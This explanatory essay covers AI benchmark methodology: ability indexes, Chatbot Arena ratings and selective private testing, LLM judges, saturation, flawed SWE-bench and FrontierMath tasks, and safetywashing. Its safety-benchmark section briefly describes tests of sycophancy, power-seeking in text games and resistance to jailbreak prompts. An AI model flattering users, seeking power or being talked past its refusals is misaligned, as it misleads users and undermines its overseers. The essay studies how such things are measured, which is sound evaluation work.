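Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines tests differently. Its Capabilities Index estimates a single ability for each model, along with a difficulty for each benchmark. If model *m* has ability $C_m$ and benchmark *b* has difficulty $D_b$, the expected score is

$$\text{score}_{mb}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $a_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores match the published ones as closely as possible.

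The index doesn't require scores from every model on the same tests, which matters because developers keep dropping old ones. If enough models were scored on both MMLU and a newer benchmark, their results show how much harder the newer one is, and the index can then compare a model from 2021 with one from 2026. Adding a weak model distorts the index much less than it distorts an average of ranks, because it only slightly changes the estimates of difficulty.

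The method depends on one number describing a model well. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across 16 systems and a large set of agent benchmarks, a single factor explained 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation across individual tasks. Some of the remaining variation is surely chance, since a system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Sixteen systems is also a small sample. But if the figures are typical, an index can show broad progress fairly well and still be a poor guide to which model is best at a particular job.

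Contamination and practice on test formats affect the index too. Training a model for many of the included tests raises its estimated ability even if it gets no better at anything else.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, doesn't use a fixed set of questions. Since 2023, visitors to its website have typed whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for chess and other sports. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A wins a vote is

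$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, ignoring ties. The operators choose the ratings that best fit all the votes, so a win against a strong model counts for more than one against a weak model, and two models' ratings can be compared even if no voter has judged them against each other.

Memorised answers help much less in the Arena because visitors keep writing new questions. But the votes measure which answer people like, and a visitor who asks about tax law may not notice that the more confident answer is wrong. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that developers can tune models to the subjects and style popular on the site.

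### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The method also assumes that the published results are a fair sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. The team found none from academic laboratories.

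As with Baidu's extra ImageNet submissions, the best of many scores is partly due to luck. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

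The paper's estimates of the total benefit are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Luck alone would probably give much less. If a margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of about 10, the best of 27 equally good models should score about 20 points above their average, and new votes after release would gradually reduce even this advantage. Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between versions, and a company that releases its best version has a fair claim to that version's rating. But Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was tuned for conversation and was not the version people could download.

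The companies also got unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. When the team raised the share of Arena data used to fine-tune a model from none to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, with limited benefits on other tasks. This doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google trained on their Arena data this way, but it shows why they might want to.

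Most of the people who wrote the paper worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. That is a reason to read the accusations carefully, though the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The paper called for the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, to three, for example.

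The Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and disputed some of the figures. They said that any developer could submit models, that one company's decision to submit more wasn't unfair to the others, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. The last point is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of versions, because a reader who knew a score was the best of 27 could allow for some luck.

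Chatbot Arena remained influential after the dispute. When Agarwal and Jain needed a list of frontier models in August 2026, they took the four models with public technical reports that ranked highest on Chatbot Arena and on Artificial Analysis, a commercial leaderboard.

### Models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and no simple program can mark an essay or a travel plan. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) therefore proposed using a strong language model to mark answers. The model can compare two answers or score each one separately. Comparisons detect small differences better, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for 100.

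Researchers now use model judges to choose training data and provide rewards in reinforcement learning, as well as to score models for leaderboards, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). A judge's preferences can therefore affect both how a model learns and how well it scores.

Those preferences are not always reasonable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several known faults, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and the order of the answers. Judges also tend to favour their own answers.

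A judge causes the most trouble when it is worse than the model it marks. Suppose a judge answers 80 of a test's 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets those 80 right and five of the other 20, so its true score is 85. Model Y gets the same 80 right and ten of the others, so its true score is 90. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from its own, so a model loses a mark for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. X therefore receives 95 and Y receives 90.

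In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) produced this reversal on MMLU with GPT-4 as the judge, using one real model and two artificially improved copies of it. When Llama 3 70B graded the ten best models on a public MMLU ranking, their order changed considerably, even though the judge was right on 79% of the questions.

A judge that agrees with human experts on a high share of answers can still rank models incorrectly. If it agrees with them on a share $r$ of the answers, its score for a model can be wrong by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. With 95% agreement, one model's score could be five points too high while another's is five points too low. To be sure of correctly ranking two models that are two points apart, researchers would need more than 99% agreement.

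Researchers can correct a judge's bias with some expert labels. They let the judge mark a very large set of answers, ask experts to mark a small sample of *n* answers, and use the sample to work out how far off the judge is:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{judge's average on the large set}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\tilde{s}_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the expert's mark for answer *i* and $\tilde{s}_i$ is the judge's, each either 0 or 1. This gives the right score on average, but it only reduces the number of expert labels needed if the two sets of marks are closely correlated. Dorner and colleagues show that even the best unbiased method of this kind can't stretch the expert labels by more than a factor of

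$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation. They then prove that if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model being marked is right, and at least half the time, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed two. A team that would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels still needs at least 500, however many answers the judge marks.

The saving is often smaller. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge correctly marks 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, $\rho^2$ is about 0.39 and the team still needs about 610 labels. Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which is a set of open-ended questions. They found that a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

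The limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, as with a yes-or-no question. On some other tasks, a judge that can run a program or look up a source may be able to check work it couldn't have done itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys systems that try to do this by adding explicit checks before they reach a verdict. Where such checks are reliable, a weaker judge could reduce the number of expert labels needed by far more than half.

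## Why do some benchmarks stay useful while others are abandoned?

ImageNet and MS COCO each guided computer vision research for years. SuperGLUE lasted less than two years, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted about 14 months. Newer benchmarks probably stop being useful sooner mainly because general-purpose models improve at almost every task at once. But some fail because their reference answers are wrong, because researchers lose interest in the question, or because nobody maintains them.

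### Four ways a benchmark ends

The best-known ending is saturation, when the top systems score too close to the ceiling to be told apart, as on GLUE and SuperGLUE.

A benchmark can also turn out to have too many errors in its answer key or tests. Users then can't tell whether a low score is due to the system's mistakes or to errors in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, lost much of its credibility for this reason.

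Sometimes the field's question changes, as when attention moved from ImageNet to large language models.

Finally, somebody has to keep the leaderboard current and the software working. When Meta closed Papers with Code, over a thousand leaderboards lost the site that hosted them. Programming benchmarks need particular care because each task runs inside an old version of a piece of software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the organisation uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers.

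| Benchmark | Launched | Ceiling reached | Main cause of decline | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009, competition from 2010 | About 2017 for five guesses, 2022 for one | Attention moved to language models, and label errors blurred the last gains | Comparing network designs, testing image generators |
| MS COCO | 2014 | Not yet | Partial decline: label errors, and only 80 categories | Standard detection test, alongside broader ones |
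| GLUE | April 2018 | July 2019 | Saturation | Small language models |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | January 2021 | Saturation | Some tasks in the BabyLM Challenge |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Progress stalled near 81% by early 2026 | Faulty tests and contamination | Rough comparisons, with a warning label |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | Saturation, after a large correction | Models behind the leaders |

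COCO has lasted partly because its scoring lets detectors keep gaining points by outlining objects more precisely. ImageNet and COCO also supplied training data, which gave researchers a reason to keep using them apart from the leaderboard.

It was easier for the two vision benchmarks to stay useful, though, because they came before general-purpose models that can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks in one day. We can't tell from six famous cases how much of COCO's durability came from good design and how much from being launched in 2014.

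### An index of saturation

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Simon Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks. They found that scores on many of them rose quickly and then levelled off, while many others were never widely used.

Ott's team didn't set a numerical test for saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed one and applied it to 60 text benchmarks for language models. They compare the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best score $s_5$, both written as fractions, on a test of *n* items:

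$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}},\qquad \text{saturation index}=e^{-R^2}$$

*R* is the gap between first and fifth place divided by its estimated standard error. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 10,000 items. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the standard error is

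$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08+0.90\times0.10}{100}}\approx0.040$$

*R* is 0.02 / 0.040, or about 0.49, and the index is about 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or higher high saturation. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has an index of 0.92 because its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 very difficult questions, has an index of 0.22, and its top five models' scores were spread over 11.4 points.

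The Indian model Sarvam-105B looks close to the frontier on MATH-500, as it did on MMLU. Agarwal and Jain list its reported MATH-500 score as 98.6%, which would have put it third among those top five. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools such as web search allowed, it scored 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5.

### How solid is "nearly half"?

The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, so their formula treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. In the example above, the usual standard error would be 0.4 points, which would put the two models almost five standard errors apart, too far to explain by chance. The index would then be close to zero, but under their formula the benchmark counts as highly saturated.

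Akhtar and colleagues made this choice because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and under the usual formula the largest would hardly ever look saturated. The choice is partly reasonable, because scores also vary with the wording of the prompt and other settings, and adding more questions doesn't remove this noise. But the square root is a convenient compromise and doesn't estimate how large the noise is.

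The choice greatly affects the results. When the team used *n* itself, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. When they compared first place with third instead of fifth, 48% did. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring band, and the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little. We can therefore trust the index to rank MATH-500 as more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, but the estimate that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the settings.

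The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly add new questions, has an index of 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation if the scores are well below the ceiling, but they admit that it is often hard to tell whether a benchmark has stagnated or reached its ceiling. The difference matters because only a stagnant benchmark leaves room for the next generation of models' scores to spread out again.

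### Do size, secrecy or age make the difference?

Akhtar and colleagues compared the index with the properties of 60 benchmarks and found that larger tests were less saturated. Part of that result comes from the formula, because the index falls as the test grows even if the scores stay the same. If the top scores are 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 on 100 items, 0.78 on 10,000 and 0.09 on a million. Larger tests do separate close models better, but that already follows from the arithmetic of sampling.

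They also conclude that keeping test data private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to tell. If saturation were unrelated to privacy, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four would be among the 31 less saturated benchmarks. Even that result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence that age matters is a little better. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference could easily be chance. Age had a more consistent effect in a statistical model that included many properties, but a model with that many properties can fit 60 benchmarks closely and still predict poorly for new ones. I find it more surprising that over 40% of the youngest benchmarks were already highly saturated.

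Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is plausible, since experts can write harder questions, but the types of benchmark also differed in age, which makes them hard to compare fairly.

The study provides very little evidence about neglected benchmarks. To be included, a benchmark needed an up-to-date leaderboard, and those drawn from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. These criteria excluded BIG-Bench, a collection of hundreds of tasks, because its leaderboard was out of date. They would also have excluded the many benchmarks that Ott's team found almost nobody using.

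### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests, some of which check the fix while others check that nothing else has broken.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used such tasks partly to judge how far a model could act on its own, one of the risks in its safety framework.

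The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found serious faults in 82 of those tasks, or 59.4%.

In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if the programmer gave the function another name. In 26 more, the tests checked for extra features, as in one task that describes a single bug but has tests for three.

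The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved every other task would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time. The real limit might have been lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter in about that version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. This proves contamination but doesn't show how many points each model gained from it.

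### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

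A model scored 80.3%, so the broken 30% of tasks can't all be impossible. Some have tests that accept an incomplete fix, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, too few to explain the score. Models must therefore be passing some tasks whose tests require things the description leaves out, either by guessing what the original programmer did or by remembering it, and neither is quite the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

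OpenAI competes on both leaderboards, which is a reason to treat its audits with some caution. But it published examples that anyone can check, and Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

Almost nobody notices faults like these at first, but they become more serious as models improve. If ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, a model that solves half of the other 90 fails 55 tasks, and the impossible ones make up 18% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the other 90 fails about 14.5 tasks, and the impossible ones make up 69%.

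### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems by professional mathematicians. Nearly all the problems are unpublished, and each has a definite answer that can be checked automatically. Tier 4, the hardest part, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which two were public examples and 48 counted towards the score.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, one problem more than its closest rival. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, solving 40 of 41 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

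Epoch AI found many errors in FrontierMath. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, including a fault in Epoch's own grading software. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The June update, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems, including the two public ones.

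The early and late scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the corrections explain only a small part of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 original problems. Even if it had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch removed, removing them would have raised its score only from 38% to 44%.

A more obvious worry is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had special access to its problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference could be chance. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of 41 problems, so it missed at most one of those Epoch withheld.

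Small test sets like Tier 4 can show large improvements but don't reliably rank models with similar scores. Each of its 48 problems is worth 2.1 percentage points, and at a score of 13% the standard error is almost 5 points. Tier 4 was useful mainly because models improved so much between releases.

### ARC-AGI and its successors

Some organisers expect their benchmark to stop being useful, so they prepare a successor. ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. A system gets a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small interactive environments in which the system has to discover the rules by acting.

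Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that has stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but that is now true only of the series as a whole, if at all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has verified a score of 98% on the first version, and Agarwal and Jain list a reported 92.5% on the second.

The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 around the benchmark's release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools to manage what the model keeps in memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only the higher score and claims that the model saturates the benchmark.

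Both scores are real, but 62.7% is the right one for comparing models because the standard harness is the same for every developer. By that measure, models still have room to improve. The 99.9% score shows that a current model can solve the environments when it has suitable software around it. I doubt that ARC-AGI-3 will separate the leading models for long.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, tried to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring task length instead of the percentage of correct answers. It records how long skilled people take to finish each task and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

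$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In principle, *h* can grow from minutes to months without reaching the top of the scale.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

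The scale has no upper limit, but METR needs longer tasks to measure stronger models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had too few that take a person several days. Such tasks are expensive because somebody has to build them and skilled people have to spend days doing them to establish how long they take.

### Harder questions and newer questions

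The simplest remedy is to start with a harder test. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) repeat advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. He considers a benchmark obsolete at release if they already score 80%.

A low starting score extends a benchmark's useful life, but not by much. FrontierMath Tier 4 began at about 5% and lasted 14 months. ARC-AGI-3 began at 0.5% and passed 60% in less than six months. Harder questions are also harder to check. Few people can verify a research-level mathematics problem, and FrontierMath needed corrections to 42% of its problems even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them.

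Another remedy is to replace the questions regularly, as LiveBench and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench do. A model can't have memorised the answers to questions published after its release. Scores can fall sharply when the questions change. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that drop may be because the rebuilt version is also harder.

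However, new questions don't keep the top models' scores distinguishable. LiveCodeBench has a saturation index of 0.77, and the differences among LiveBench's top five models would be within the noise even under the ordinary standard error. Models that are equally good at one kind of question will score equally on new questions of that kind. Refreshing a benchmark makes its scores more trustworthy, but only harder questions, or more of them, can better distinguish the top models.

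### Unsolved problems

A benchmark made of open research problems has no answer key that could leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

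Epoch AI says people were already using Erdős's problems as an informal measure of AI's mathematical ability. Those results were hard to compare, because a success might have involved a lot of human help or many unreported failures. The new benchmark gives every model the same problems and budget, with no human help.

Testing systems on Erdős's conjectures in Lean avoids two of the worst problems with earlier benchmarks, because the computer checks the proof and no system can have memorised it. But if someone translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, a system might prove something easier than what Erdős asked.

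Once a proof is public, later models can learn it, so the problem no longer tests them fairly. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the conjectures may stay out of reach for decades. When a model scores 3%, solving one more problem raises its score by half, so the benchmark can't yet rank models precisely. It is better suited to showing whether AI can do new mathematics. Most subjects also lack anything like Lean, so the approach would be much harder to copy in law or medicine.

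### Questions written to fool the model

Adversarial collection makes the test harder as models improve. People write questions to fool the current best model, developers train a better model on those questions, and people then try to fool the new one. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform for this. The platform builds on earlier projects such as Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs collected over several rounds, on which GPT-3 did barely better than guessing.

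*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports an unusually long trial in which online workers wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds under each of three conditions: with no model to fool, with a model that never changed, and with a model that the researchers kept updating. Workers fooled the unchanging model at a roughly constant rate, but fooled the updated one less and less often. The updated model was evidently learning from its mistakes, so each new failure took more work to find.

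*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies how far this process can go. It generously assumes that the writers can find all of a model's mistakes, and that developers can always train a model that errs on no more than a small share ε of its training data.

Suppose the first model is wrong on a share ε of all cases. The organisers collect those cases and mix them half and half with the original data. The second model may be wrong on a share ε of the mixture. Even if all its mistakes are in the half made of old failures, it gets at most 2ε of that half wrong. The two models are therefore wrong together on at most

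$$\varepsilon\times2\varepsilon=2\varepsilon^2$$

of all cases. The same reasoning applies to a third model. If the three then vote, the answer is wrong only where at least two of them are, so the error is at most a small multiple of ε². With ε at 5%, ε² is 0.25%, a large improvement in three rounds.

After that, more rounds may bring no improvement. Each round adds another batch of old failures, so every earlier batch becomes a smaller part of the mixture. A model can go back to failing an entire earlier batch and still have a low enough overall error. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error never falls below the order of ε², however the organisers weight the batches. This is a worst-case result, so a real benchmark might do better, but simulations on two popular datasets suggested that the problem can occur in practice.

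Wrong labels make things worse because a good model appears to fail when it answers a mislabelled example correctly. A search for the model's failures therefore collects more and more mislabelled examples, much as faulty tasks came to dominate the failures on SWE-bench Verified. Careful checking reduces the problem, and in the 20-round trial other workers verified every label, but people sometimes disagree about the right answer.

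Shirali and colleagues also describe a layered design, in which organisers run several of these sequences and feed the combined results into another. Two layers reduce the error to the order of ε³, but they require far more rounds of data collection and training, which few organisers could manage.

The proof concerns how much models improve by training on the collected failures. Adversarial questions could still be useful for ranking models, which is what most leaderboards are for. But questions written to fool one model are likely to be unusually hard for that model and similar ones, so a model with different weaknesses may look better than it is.

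## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general ability?

Safety benchmarks test whether an AI system avoids causing harm, for example by answering truthfully, treating different groups fairly or refusing to help with a crime. Developers cite the scores as evidence that a new model is safer than the last one. But a more capable model often does better on these tests even if nobody has worked on its safety.

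*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked models' general ability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A larger study from 2026 supports part of the paper's argument and also finds that benchmarks for the same kind of safety often rank models quite differently.

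### Comparing two rankings

The team began with 26 chat models, from a tiny version of Qwen to Mixtral 8x22B, and 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They put the 12 sets of scores on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then combined them into one capability score for each model *i*:

$$C_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

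Here $z_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark *j*. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, sets the weights $w_j$ to spread the models' capability scores as widely as possible. Models that did better on one benchmark mostly did better on the others, and the capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results.

Next, the team ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings matched with Spearman's correlation. For *n* models, if $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and there are no ties,

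$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If five models keep the same order except that second and third place swap, ρ is 0.9.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

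### Which benchmarks followed ability?

These are some of the results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| Adversarial NLI | Solving inference problems written to fool older models | 0.82 |
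| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would like | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning votes from visitors | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making similar decisions about different groups of people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
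| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Some of the benchmarks at the top of the list may not look like safety tests. QuALITY is there because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are there because developers often describe matching human preferences as alignment, and people prefer capable assistants.

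ETHICS and the sycophancy test both concern good behaviour, but their scores correlate with general ability in opposite directions. ETHICS measures whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and capable models know more about most things. The sycophancy test measures what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and tendencies may explain the results, but warn against using it to predict how scores on a new benchmark will correlate with ability.

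A harder test can still measure the same thing. AdvGLUE tests a model's robustness by rewording GLUE questions and adding typos and irrelevant sentences. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, compared with 0.62 for the original GLUE tasks.

Dan Hendrycks, one of the authors, helped create several of the benchmarks in the study, so he had an interest in the results. The results don't obviously favour his work, since MACHIAVELLI did well and ETHICS did badly.

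### How a score can rise without safety research

Calibration is a safety property because people need to know when to distrust a model. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right with frequency *a*, then

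$$\text{Brier score}=(a-c)^2+a(1-a)$$

The first term is the calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy.

Suppose an old model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Its developer then trains a larger model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer but is right only 90% of the time. The new model makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies, yet its Brier score improves to 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The developer could truthfully report that the score had halved, although calibration had become worse.

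Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure based on calibration error alone. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy hardly changes between them.

### Objections to the test

A property can matter even if it improves with ability. A hospital wants a model that doesn't repeat medical myths, whether the improvement came from safety research or a bigger training run. Ren and colleagues reply that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. That is sensible advice for choosing a research project, but the hospital can still use the benchmark score. The score doesn't show that the model is safer in other ways, since a larger model can probably also provide more information about weapons.

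A correlation across models also can't show whether a particular safety method works. If a new training method added five points to every model's TruthfulQA score, the models would stay in the same order and the correlation wouldn't change. To test the method, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it. *Safetywashing* accepts this but doubts that people will stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. It points to research on whether image classifiers can cope with damaged pictures, where early measures adjusted for general accuracy but later work gradually stopped using them.

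The sample is also small. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would have a margin of error from about 0.3 to 0.8, and models from the same family aren't independent. The models also differ greatly in ability, which tends to raise correlations. Among ImageNet networks, the link between ImageNet accuracy and performance on practical tasks nearly vanished once researchers left out the weakest networks. The link between ability and safety scores could similarly weaken if researchers compared only leading models.

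Finally, all of the models predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### A larger study with newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. The set included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, but not the most capable models of 2026. They repeated their main analyses separately on models released before and after October 2024, and eight of nine results held in both groups. The ninth had the same direction in both groups but was no longer statistically clear.

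Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other kinds of safety. This supports the earlier study, but less convincingly than the individual cases do, since the average difference in correlation was only 0.04 (0.06 among the newer models).

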